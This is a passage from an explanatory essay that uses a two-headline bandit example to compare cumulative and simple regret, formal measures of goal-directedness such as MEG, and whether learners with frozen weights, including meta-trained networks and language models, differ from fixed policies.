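### Two kinds of regret

Bandit theory has separate measures for steering and searching. The regret used so far is cumulative. It adds up the losses on every visit, so it judges how well an algorithm steers. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study simple regret, which judges only the final pick. If the algorithm recommends arm $J_n$ after $n$ rounds, its simple regret is

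$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}.$$

Cumulative regret matters in a trial with seriously ill patients, because a wrong treatment harms someone. A cosmetics company that tests several formulas for a cream before selling one is concerned with simple regret, since it cares about the formula it ends up with.

An algorithm that steers well can also pick a decent headline. If it recommends each headline with a probability equal to that headline's share of the visits, its expected simple regret is its expected cumulative regret divided by the number of visits, $n$. A learner that loses an expected 30 clicks over 1,000 visits would then have an expected simple regret of 0.03.

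However, Bubeck and colleagues prove that very good steering limits how quickly the final pick can improve. Suppose an algorithm guarantees that, whatever the click rates, its expected cumulative regret is at most a constant times some function $\varepsilon(n)$. Take any set of three or more click rates that are all different and all below 100%. There is then at least one way of assigning those rates to the headlines for which

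$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \geq \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two highest rates and $D$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$. For fixed click rates, UCB's cumulative regret grows like $\ln n$, so its simple regret can't shrink faster than some power of $n$. If the algorithm instead gives every headline an equal share of visits and then picks the one with the best average, simple regret shrinks exponentially.

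A learner with low cumulative regret soon stops showing headlines that look bad. Suppose it shows such a headline about $\ln n$ times in $n$ visits, which is 7 times in 1,000 visits and 14 times in a million. If that headline is actually the best one, with a click rate of 50%, it has a 1 in 128 chance of getting no clicks in 7 showings and a 1 in 16,384 chance in 14. An equal split among three headlines would show it 333 times in the first 1,000 visits, and the chance of no clicks would be less than 1 in $10^{100}$.

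"Always A" has no regret of either kind in world 1, just because A happens to be better there. The theorem's lower bound on simple regret is therefore guaranteed only for some assignment of the rates. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, shortens the result to a claim that simple regret is always at least $\exp(-C\bar{R}_n)$, where $\bar{R}_n$ is a form of cumulative regret. Taken literally, this is false for a rule that always shows the best arm, because it would put the rule's simple regret at 1 or more when it is actually 0.

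The two-headline example has too few options for the theorem to apply, and the conflict disappears there. A click on A and a failure to click on B are equally good evidence for world 1, so each visit gives a hint that is right 90% of the time, whichever headline the site shows. After two visits, the hints agree on the right world with probability 0.81 and disagree with probability 0.18. If the site settles disagreements with a coin flip, it picks the better headline 90% of the time and has a simple regret of 0.08. This is true whether the data come from the small learner or from an A/B test that shows each headline once. But over those two visits, the learner loses 0.48 clicks on average, while the A/B test loses 0.8.

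That result depends on the two worlds being mirror images. On most sites, clicks on A reveal little about B.

Even with many options, the conflict may not matter at realistic numbers of visits. Bubeck and colleagues ran simulations with 20 arms and found that UCB made better final picks than equal testing when the number of rounds was moderate. Equal testing eventually does better, but by then simple regret is usually tiny, sometimes too small for the computer to represent. So the theorem doesn't show that a company would choose better headlines with an A/B test than with a bandit.

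Later work treats the two aims as a trade-off. *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (2021) shows that when the number of rounds is fixed, any algorithm has to compromise between low regret and finding the best arm. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) penalizes an experiment by $c$ times its length plus its regret. As $c$ approaches zero, the best strategy is the one with the lowest regret, and as $c$ grows, it is the one that finishes soonest. The experimenter sets $c$, so how far the algorithm should search or steer depends on how much the experimenter values finishing early relative to low regret.

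The same code can be used for selection or control. If a company ran UCB on paid testers whose clicks earned nothing, and then launched the winner, it would be using UCB for selection, whereas running it on the live site would be control. Demski notes a similar shift in reinforcement learning, which began as a method for online problems but is now often used offline to produce an agent.

### Structure, behavior and prediction

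One reviewer of Demski's essay thinks the important division is between what a system does internally and how it behaves. The reviewer calls internal search "internal optimization" and uses Flint's optimizing systems to define "external optimization". By these definitions, the small learner does only external optimization, because it has no internal search but reliably returns to its usual click rate after a disturbance.

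The reviewer also thinks anything that optimizes internally must optimize externally. A commenter disagreed, because a search depends on a model of the world, and the model may be wrong. For example, if tastes reverse in every city, the scoring policy still finds the headline with the highest predicted click rate, but that headline is now always the worse one. The reviewer replied that the program still drives its own variables towards a target. The claim then holds only if the boundary is drawn inside the program, where clicks no longer matter.

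Raymond Douglas, who researches agency and optimization, makes a different distinction in *Optimisation* (2026), between behavior guided by predictions about how to get a result and behavior that exists because a process selected it for getting that result. For example, a hacker uses predictions to find a way into a secure system, whereas bacteria become resistant to antibiotics through selection. Douglas uses "selection" more narrowly than Demski, whose version includes searches that rely on predictions.

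By this standard, the small learner is selective, because it keeps a headline that worked and makes no forecast. A Bayesian bandit is predictive, because it estimates click rates and uses them to choose. Douglas counts behavior as predictive if a predicting entity designed it, so the rule "Always A" is predictive if an editor chose it based on a forecast, and selective if it is what remained after a trial.

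Douglas warns that people who mistake selection for prediction will expect a system to cope with new conditions better than it does. Predictive systems generalize better than selective ones, but only within their model of the world. The scoring policy may do well with a new article on a familiar topic, but not if readers' tastes reverse.

One commenter doubted that gradient descent is selective, since it has no competing candidates and no step that rejects any. Another replied that each update can count as a choice among all the possible small steps. The disagreement matters for learners that adjust a model's weights a little after each batch of clicks, without listing rival policies. If such adjustments aren't a search, Hubinger and colleagues' definition may exclude many of the learners that companies use.

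### What would settle the point

Whether a bandit algorithm is searching or steering depends mostly on how it is used, so inspecting the code wouldn't settle the question. The company can answer it by saying whether clicks during the trial count. If they do, the algorithm is steering, and cumulative regret is the right measure. If only the launched headline matters, it is searching.

It is harder to say whether the scoring policy is an optimizer and the table isn't. In *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a 2026 forum discussion, the main answer calls the exact boundary an open research question. It links to Flint's essay and treats being an optimizer as a matter of degree. The glossary entry *Optimization*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, first describes optimization as a way people view a process, then describes a process that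 searches for plans.

An experiment could at least show whether it is useful to distinguish policies that search internally from those that don't. Researchers could train two kinds of policy to the same click rate on the same readers, one that scores each headline by predicted clicks and one that maps readers directly to headlines. They could then freeze both and test them on unfamiliar headlines and a different mix of readers. If Hubinger and colleagues are right that search supports a coherent objective, the scoring policies should choose popular headlines more reliably than the direct ones in this test. If both kinds do equally well, the definition would draw a distinction with no practical use.

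## What measures of goal-directedness give for each candidate

Some researchers have tried to measure goal pursuit with a score calculated from a system's behavior. With the two headlines, the fixed rule scores higher if the observer already knows the click rates, and the learner scores higher if both worlds are still possible.

### How MEG turns a goal into predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's intentional stance with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better an observer can predict a policy's choices by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

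The goal is a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, the observer finds the policy that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible. These "maximum entropy" policies range from terrible to perfect, so a clumsy system can still count as pursuing the goal. The observer then picks the one that best predicts the real policy $\pi$ and compares its predictions with chance:

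$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

$\Pi_U$ is the set of maximum entropy policies, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available for decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The measure is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Perfectly predicting a choice between two options scores $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, relative to a coin flip.

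The paper's example is another mouse looking for cheese. This one observes whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single decision, a maximum entropy policy gives each option a weight of $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favors better options. With $\beta = \ln 2$, the weights are 2 for going towards the cheese and ½ for going away, which matches the mouse's 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 if the policy chose at random, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

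Rescaling the utility doesn't change the MEG score, and a policy that can't influence the outcome scores 0. The method for computing MEG starts from random guessing and adjusts $\beta$ using the gap between the real policy's average utility and the model's. It uses no other information about the real policy, so two policies that face the same problem and get the same average utility get the same score, however differently they work.

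MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row, and 30% of the time wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. In the first experiment, policies acted at random with probability ε and optimally otherwise. The score for the environment's own reward was 2.4 nats with ε at 10%, 0.20 at 50% and 0.001 at 80%. The researchers also used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted each policy, which gave scores of 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10 for the same three values of ε.

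The second experiment used optimal policies and made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four. Scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The paper describes this as a decline, though the last score is higher than the third, and explains that doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization when many policies do well. Scores for the best goal found by search stayed between 32 and 35, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted that behavior well. The search can miss the best goal, so its scores are lower bounds.

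### Scoring the two headlines

For the headlines, the utility is the number of clicks, and the decisions are which headline to show on each of the two visits. Suppose the observer knows that this is world 1. A click-seeker would then favor A equally strongly on both visits, so each maximum entropy policy shows A with some fixed probability $q$. The fixed rule matches $q = 1$ and scores $2 \ln 2 = 1.386$ nats, the maximum for two choices.

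The learner shows A 50% of the time on the first visit and 90% on the second. The best single value of $q$ is the average, 0.7, and the score is

$$2\,(\ln 2 + 0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) = 0.165.$$

Now suppose the two worlds are equally likely and the observer doesn't know which it is. On the first visit, both headlines have the same expected clicks, so a click-seeker has no reason to prefer one. On the second visit, it should repeat a headline that got a click and switch after a miss. The learner does this. It scores 0 for the first visit and $\ln 2$ for the second, or 0.693 in total, the most that any policy can score for seeking clicks in this problem. The fixed rule repeats A whatever happened, which is right half the time, no better than chance, so it scores 0.

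| What the observer assumes | Fixed rule (always A) | Small learner |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 for certain | 1.386 | 0.165 |
| World 1 with probability 70% | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Either world, equally likely | 0 | 0.693 |

The order reverses because a click-seeker would choose differently in the two cases. When A is known to be better, a click-seeker shows A, so a learner that starts with a coin flip looks less goal-directed. When the better headline is unknown, a click-seeker responds to the first visitor, which only the learner does. The scores are equal at 70%, where the two also have the same expected number of clicks. These points must coincide because MEG depends only on average utility once the problem is fixed.

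The even-odds calculation is better evidence about goals than the calculation for world 1 alone. In world 1, the goals "show A" and "get clicks" lead to the same action, so the fixed rule's high score isn't evidence for one over the other. The site's operators also didn't know which world they were in when they chose the software, so an observer who assumes world 1 is judging with hindsight.

Hindsight is less of a problem over many visits. If the small learner keeps running in world 1, its score rises to about 0.37 nats per visit, while the fixed rule's stays at 0.69. UCB's score per visit would also approach 0.69, since it eventually shows the better headline almost every time. But a score can stay low for as long as exploration continues. With ten candidate articles and MSN's rate of random choices, even if the odds could be predicted perfectly from a goal, the score would be at most 1.04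 nats per choice, out of a possible 2.30.

### The agent-or-device probability

Orseau and colleagues compare a goal with a "device" description rather than with random guessing, which is the baseline in MEG.

In world 1, a device description that ignores context always ties with the agent description, as it did for "always A", so the probability of "agent" is also exactly ½ for the learner and for any other sequence of headlines.

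The comparison becomes informative if the site repeats the two-visit trial 40 times and a coin flip picks the world each time. The device description can now use four contexts, defined by the last headline and whether the visitor clicked it. The agent description assumes an agent that starts with even odds on the two worlds and updates them, which the framework of Orseau and colleagues allows. Only second visits count, because neither headline is better on the first visit.

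On average, the learner meets each context ten times and always makes the same choice there. The device description has to learn each context separately and gives these choices a probability of $(1/11)^4$, or 1 in 14,641. Under the agent description, all 40 are better choices, which has a probability of 1/41. The probability that the learner is an agent is therefore

$$\frac{1/41}{1/41 + 1/14{,}641} = \frac{14{,}641}{14{,}682} \approx 99.7\%.$$

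It is already 76% after four trials, if each context has come up once.

Only two contexts occur under the fixed rule, a click on A and no click on A, about 20 times each. The rule shows A every time, and the device description gives this a probability of $(1/21)^2$, or 1 in 441. Under the agent description, 20 of the choices are better and 20 are worse. The odds against the agent description are about 13 billion to one.

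The two measures agree when both worlds are possible and disagree when the world is known. In world 1, MEG gives "always A" the maximum score because the goal makes it easy to predict. Orseau and colleagues' formula gives it only a 50% probability of being an agent, because the problem is small enough for a simple rule to predict it equally well. The measures also differ in how they compare "always A" in world 1 with the earlier ten-city policy, if the observer knows the click rates. Over ten visits, MEG gives both policies 6.93 nats, but Orseau and colleagues' formula gives the ten-city policy a 99% probability of being an agent and "always A" 50%.

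### Counting the rewards a policy is good for

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from possible goals and count how often each policy turns up. One way to draw a policy is to pick its actions at random. Another is to draw a random reward function and then find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. Their score is the ratio

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}.$$

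A policy that is good for many reward functions scores above 1. A third method assigns rewards to only a few states or transitions, so policies usually have to look further ahead. Xu and Rivera treat such sparse rewards as simpler goals.

The probabilities are hard to compute directly, so a classifier is trained to predict which method produced a policy. If each method supplied half of the examples and the classifier gives "random reward" a probability of $p$, the score is $p/(1-p)$.

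The first test used 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions. The classifier's most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies from random rewards tended to avoid this and to keep more states within reach. In less structured problems, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so the classifier had little pattern to detect.

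In a simulated taxi game, the classifier could distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones, but tests on new policies were inconclusive. One test failed because the ratings hardly changed when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that it got stuck in loops.

Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some versions got feedback on one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others on every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations ranked new versions in the right order on a second set of problems. This shows that the classifier can detect how a model was trained, but it doesn't establish that sparse feedback produces goal pursuit. Xu and Rivera call the results preliminary.

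Xu and Rivera's score can't distinguish between fixed policies on a bandit. If each combination of city and headline gets an independent random reward, either headline is equally likely to be the better one in each city, so all 1,024 ten-city policies are optimal equally often and score 1. Sparse rewards give the same result. The clues that worked in the experiments were about moving between states, and a bandit's choices don't affect which visitor comes next. Xu and Rivera also argue, loosely, that short-sighted policies will score low.

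The score becomes useful if the random rewards are tied to clicks, so that a click is sometimes good and sometimes bad. A deterministic rule for two visits consists of a first headline and a response to each of four possible results, so there are 32 rules. In world 1, "always A" is the best rule when clicks are good, which is half the time, so it scores 16. A learner that starts with A and then repeats or switches scores 0. If both worlds are equally likely, the order reverses, as it does with MEG, and "always A" scores 0 while the learner scores 8.

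### Where a high score can mislead

The first problem is that MEG gives a policy that minimizes clicks the same score as one that maximizes them. "Always A" also scores 1.386 in world 2, because it is perfectly predictable as an attempt to avoid clicks. When both worlds are possible, the reversed learner, which switches after a click and repeats after a miss, scores 0.693, the same as the ordinary learner. MacDermott and colleagues discuss this in a footnote and suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. The agent-or-device calculation has the same problem. It allows agents any error rate up to 100%, so it also gives the reversed learner 99.7%, the same as the ordinary one.

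*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, 0 random performance, and a negative score worse than random. With even odds on the two worlds, random choice averages 1 click and a system that remembers one visit can average at most 1.32. On a linear scale set by these two figures, the small learner scores 1 and the reversed learner −1. The scale can't be applied to the fixed rule, which has no input to use and so couldn't beat random choice.

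The choice of variables matters even more than the sign. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. If the goal concerns which headlines appear rather than whether visitors click them, the fixed rule scores 1.386 even when both worlds are equally likely. The learner scores 0 for that goal, because its sequence of headlines looks like coin flips to someone who ignores the clicks. The agent-or-device probability shifts in the same way. If the observer adds "keep A on the screen" as a second possible goal, the fixed rule's probability of being an agent over the 40 trials rises from almost zero to 84%.

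MEG also doesn't reliably distinguish a goal from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate variable, it is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. On a site where headlines affect revenue only through the number of clicks, a policy that seeks revenue would therefore score at least as high for clicks as for revenue. Thumbtack's messages probably affected conversions in ways that the same-day signal didn't capture, in which case they wouldn't fit this condition.

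In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from problems like these. They doubt that a formula can decide whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. For them, a score describes the fit between a system and the model someone has chosen for it, rather than an objective property of the system. The headline scores support the claim that a score depends on the chosen model. But once the observer has fixed the goal, the worlds and the information available, the score no longer depends on the observer's judgment. For example, the fixed rule can't score above 0 for seeking clicks when both worlds are equally likely.

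Finally, a MEG score describes behavior only under the conditions of measurement. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice takes them to different places. They suggest measuring MEG after interventions too, as in the swap test. For example, an observer could fit a click-seeking model to each system in world 1 and use it to predict choices in world 2. The learner's model would still score 0.165 nats. The fixed rule's model would predict B with certainty and be wrong both times, so it would score minus infinity.

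### Tests that look inside or use a checklist

A high behavioral score doesn't show how a system makes its choices. In the ten-city example, the scoring policy and its lookup table get identical scores on every measure above.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioral tests with a search for goal-related information inside the system. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a grid, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no statistically significant difference to performance. Moving from world 1 to world 2 also leaves the difficulty unchanged, because it only swaps the roles of A and B. The small learner passes the same test, with 1.32 expected clicks in both worlds, and the fixed rule fails it.

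The language model was less reliable when the grid contained a key it didn't need. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. The researchers trained classifiers on the model's activations and could recover a rough map of the grid, including the goal's location, and some of the moves the model was about to make. The model's actions broadly fitted this map.

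Rajcic and Søgaard trained each of up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks and tried to identify the task from the raw weights, but their classifiers did no better than chance. This is harder than using activations, because many different weights can do the same job, whereas activations show what a network is doing with a particular input. Their result therefore doesn't rule out finding a predicted click rate inside a scoring policy. Arghal and colleagues let the model see the whole grid to keep exploration from complicating the results, so their experiment provides little evidence about learning by trial and error.

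Checklists are stricter. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) requires an agent to have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep a representation of its environment between interactions. The fixed rule fails the last condition. The small learner remembers one visit but doesn't plan, and even UCB only compares scores for the next choice, so ordinary bandit learners also seem to fail the planning condition.

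*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes a test of intentionality by Chiappetta and Mahari that would probably give the same result for the small learner. The lowest level of its scale for purpose is purely reactive behavior with no representation of a goal, and repeating or switching after each visit fits that description. Such tests are meant for sorting language-model systems, where multi-step plans are common, and are less useful for comparing two simple rules that both score at the lowest level.

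### Whether a measure can score the whole loop

MEG requires a distinction between the decisions and what they affect. Orseau and colleagues likewise assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs. If the system includes the visitors, their clicks are among its decisions.

The measure gives misleading scores when the whole loop is treated as the agent, with headlines and clicks as its decisions and clicks as its goal. A maximum entropy policy for this goal can "choose" to click whatever the headline, so the headlines add nothing to the score. The score depends only on how far the click rate is from 50%, the rate expected by chance. With the fixed rule in world 1, visitors click 90% of the time, so the loop scores 0.74 nats over two visits. But a site with a 5% click rate would score 0.49 nats per visit for avoiding clicks, even if its software were choosing the best headlines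 available.

A target outside the loop, such as the company's revenue, makes more sense. But MEG also requires the observer to try other policies in the same environment, and nobody can replace the visitors' responses with a maximum entropy version. At most, an observer could change the software and leave the visitors as they are, which amounts to scoring the learner.

The calculation gets harder if the visitors also adapt. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of two mice whose best moves depend on each other's, and they argue that the calculations soon become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. A textbook bandit avoids this problem because its click rates are fixed and visits come one at a time, but a site whose readers learn to distrust its headlines may face it.

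Other measures apply to the interaction itself. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines "bi-predictability" as

$$P = \frac{MI(S, A; S')}{H(S) + H(A) + H(S')}.$$

$S$ is the information the agent uses to act, $A$ is its action and $S'$ is the resulting state. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $MI$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing $S$ and $A$ reduces uncertainty about $S'$. If $S$ is the learner's current snapshot and $S'$ is whether the visitor clicks, the small learner scores about 0.13 in the long run in world 1. The fixed rule scores 0 because its action never varies. Choosing headlines by coin flip scores 0.27, more than the learner, because the headlines vary more and the clicks reflect that variation. The measure captures how closely actions and responses are connected, not whether the actions serve a goal. The score also depends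 on which variables are used. If $S'$ is the next snapshot, the learner scores 0 in world 1, since headline A has a 90% chance of coming next whichever headline is on screen.

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proposes intervening separately on a system and its environment to measure how much each affects the other. The observer chooses the boundary between them. At both sites, changing the headline changes visitors' clicks, but changing the recorded click changes the next headline only at the site with the learner. This distinguishes the learner from the fixed rule without assuming a goal, but doesn't distinguish it from its reversed version. The paper accordingly treats the exchange as necessary for adaptive regulation and doesn't equate interaction with agency.

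The framework of Jørgensen and colleagues may come closest to scoring the whole loop. They count a group as a collective agent if they can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational. For a bandit loop, the test would be whether assuming a single goal predicts headlines and clicks together better than modeling the software and the visitors separately. That seems unlikely on an ordinary news site, where readers click on what interests them and have no stake in the site's click rate. It is more plausible for the assistive bandit, where the person and the machine have the same reward.

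### A measurement on a live bandit

A real site could supply much of the information needed to compute MEG, because an observer can use the probabilities in its log to estimate how maximum entropy policies would have performed.

Engineers could change the click rates by taking pairs of headlines with clearly different rates and swapping the texts behind their ID numbers at random times. Readers would still see ordinary headlines, but software that identifies articles by number would now be operating in world 2 instead of world 1. The site would randomly assign visitors to either a frozen snapshot or the live learner, and allow time for retraining after each swap.

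Before the exchange, the observer would fit a goal description and a device description to each system. Afterwards, the observer would compare how well the two descriptions predict each system's behavior, without refitting them. The score would be signed so that avoiding clicks doesn't count as seeking them. If the goal description predicts the learner better and the device description predicts the snapshot better, that would favor the view that the learner is the agent.

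A policy that reads headline text needs a different test, because it would choose the same headline under its new number. The site could hold back some articles and check whether the goal predicts how a frozen snapshot of the policy ranks them. If the goal predicts the rankings better than a device description with the same information, there is a good case for calling the snapshot an agent in familiar conditions, even if it can't adapt when tastes change.

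The device description of the learner would also need access to the click history for the comparison to be fair. For the small learner, such a description could predict every choice as well as the goal does, since "repeat after a click, switch after a miss" covers everything the learner can do. A goal has more room to predict better than the device description when the learner has a long memory, because most of that learner's histories never occur twice.

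## Whether a learner is more than a fixed rule with memory

The small learner's instructions fit in a short table and never change, just like the policy "always A". This weakens the case for locating agency in the learner, which rests on the learner changing while a policy stays the same.

| Last visit | Next headline |
|---|---|
| None yet | A or B, by coin flip |
| A shown, click | A |
| A shown, no click | B |
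| B shown, click | B |
| B shown, no click | A |

Any update rule allows the same rewriting. Suppose the learner's memory is $m_t$ and the update rule is $U$. After a visit with headline $a_t$ and result $r_t$, the memory becomes

$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t, a_t, r_t).$$

The update rule $U$ and the starting memory are fixed, so the history of headlines and results determines the memory, and the memory determines the odds for the next headline. A single fixed policy that takes the whole history as input can therefore replace $U$ and all its snapshots. That policy may be awkward to write down, because with two headlines each visit has four possible outcomes, which gives about $10^{602}$ histories of 1,000 visits. UCB depends only on each headline's showings and clicks, which leaves about 168 million cases.

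If a learner is just a fixed policy with a longer input, it isn't obvious what the learner view adds to the policy view.

### Learning relative to a set of behaviors

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, start from this equivalence. They define an agent as a function from histories to the odds of each action, and see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. They still want to say that some agents learn, so they choose a reference set of behaviors, called a basis, and describe an agent as switching between its members. If $\lambda(h)$ is the agent's odds after history $h$, and a learning rule $\sigma$ picks a base behavior for each history, the description fits when

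$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$$

for every history that can occur.

For the small learner, an obvious basis is "always A", "always B" and "flip a coin". The learner starts with the coin, then keeps switching between the other two for as long as the site runs, because even the better headline sometimes gets no click. Abel and colleagues call a learner that never stops switching a continual learning agent. An A/B test doesn't qualify, because it stops switching once it has a winner.

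They prove in Theorem 3.1 that for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases don't contain the agent but can produce it by switching between behaviors. For "always A", one such basis contains a behavior that shows A on odd visits and B on even ones, and another that does the reverse. Switching between them before every visit shows A every time, so "always A" never stops learning relative to this basis. But if the basis contains the repeat-or-switch rule, the small learner has already finished learning before the first visitor arrives, because it has nothing left to search for.

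The theorem shows that a function from histories to actions counts as learning or not learning only relative to a chosen basis. It doesn't show that "always A" learns in any interesting sense. Abel and colleagues claim only that an agent behaves as if it were searching.

They consider whether this makes their definition empty. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning will need some arbitrary reference point, but argue that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice because designers can build only certain things. For example, a neural network of a given size supplies a natural basis, with one member for each setting of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

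The practical reply works well for bandits. MSN's front-end held maps from context to article, and the running system moved among them. "Always A" is one such map, so a system that always shows A never has to move to another. Nobody would build a server that alternates headlines just so that another program could cancel the alternation. But the reply also makes learning depend on how the system is built. If someone moves the record of the last click onto the front-end server, the server can hold the repeat-or-switch rule, and the same behavior no longer counts as learning. So here too, whether the system counts as learning depends on a reference frame.

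Abel and colleagues tested whether a learner benefits from continuing to switch by simulating a grid world that had ten versions and a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing version at each step. Over 250 runs, a learner that kept adjusting at a constant rate received more reward on average than one whose adjustments shrank to zero. In a world like this, it makes little sense to judge a learner by the policy it ends with. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) lists the focus on optimal policies among four foundations of the field that work against continual learning.

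### Networks that learn with frozen weights

Whether a frozen network can still adapt depends on its input. Suppose we train a network with no input to choose between two arms, then freeze it. It becomes another "always A" rule. Suppose we train a second network the same way, but give it the history of its choices and rewards. If someone swaps the arms after this network is frozen, it may choose the wrong arm five times, get no reward, and then switch to the other, even though its weights haven't changed.

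Five failures is a reasonable threshold for switching. Suppose the two worlds of the headline example swap about once in 10,000 visits, and A has been doing well for a long time. Each visitor who ignores A multiplies the odds of a swap by nine. After four failures in a row, the odds still favor bad luck, but after the fifth they favor a swap. An engineer could replace the network with one line of code, "switch after five failures", which would handle the same situation.

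Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Its inputs were its last choice, the last reward and the trial number. It played 20,000 two-armed bandit problems of 100 trials each, with new random success rates for each problem. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new problems. Its regret was lower than that of UCB or Thompson sampling, but higher than that of the Gittins index, a method that plays optimally given the true prior. These figures are averages for the best five of 100 training settings, so they don't show how well such training usually works.

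Another of their tasks is equivalent to the two-headline example, with the same 90% and 10% rates. Networks trained on tasks with this mirror-image structure did about as well as the Gittins index. But when Wang and colleagues withheld the reward input, performance fell to chance even on this task. The network still had its memory and a record of its choices, but no information about their outcomes.

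A frozen network can also give up reward to get information. Another experiment had eleven arms and five pulls. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the last gave at most 1, but its exact reward revealed which arm gave 5. The trained network pulled the informative arm first, which gave 0.85 less on average than a random pull of the others, and then pulled the arm that gave 5 four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other ten arms one by one, as Thompson sampling did, averages 11.

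In a further test, success rates drifted quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The frozen network behaved as if its learning rate were higher in the fast-drifting episodes.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) ran similar experiments in *RL²* and concluded that the "learned agent thus also acts as the learning algorithm". The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandit problems.

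| | Random | UCB | Gittins index | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 arms, 500 pulls | 249.8 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network performs worse than the Gittins index when there are many arms and many pulls. But when Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the index, it matched the index's performance. The weakness was therefore in the original training, since a frozen network of this design can hold all the memory the task needs.

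Later work compared what happens inside such networks with ideal play. An ideal player doesn't need the full history, only the part that bears on the choice. In the headline example this is a single number $d$, the number of visits that pointed to world 1 minus the number that pointed to world 2. Starting from even odds, the probability of world 1 is

$$\frac{9^d}{1+9^d},$$

and the best rule shows A when $d$ is positive and B when it is negative. After one visit this is the repeat-or-switch rule. The two can part on the fourth visit: if A gets two clicks and then a miss, $d$ is 1 and the ideal player keeps A, while the small learner switches. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) reports that the internal states of trained networks encode summaries of this kind, and that a Bayes-optimal player's computations can approximately simulate theirs. *Modeling Human Exploration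 Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses both vocabularies for such a network, calling it a history-dependent policy and also a free-standing learning algorithm.

The forum post *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* reports an interview with Matt Botvinick, one of Wang's co-authors, and treats learning without weight changes as a striking discovery. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that it is basic theory. When part of the situation is hidden, a good policy has to depend on history, which he equates with learning. He thought it reasonable to describe the network either as responding to its observations or as containing a separate learning algorithm.

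Another commenter pointed out that the network could be following a simple heuristic, such as usually picking whichever arm had given the most reward over the last ten steps. A reply cited research suggesting that these networks do something closer to Bayesian inference. Either way, good performance with frozen weights isn't evidence of internal search, because the small learner adapts without comparing anything.

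### Language models as bandit players

A language model in use also has frozen weights, but its input is the text so far, which can include every earlier choice and reward. In 2024, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested how well models explore in this setting in *Can large language models explore in-context?*. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) summarizes that work and a later study as showing that the models often explored too little and stuck with an option that had given a reward, although some prompts got better results from GPT-4. One measure used since then is the share of runs in which the model never picks the best arm in the second half, which *DORA Explorer* (2026) calls suffix failure frequency. A fixed rule that starts on the wrong arm fails this way in every run.

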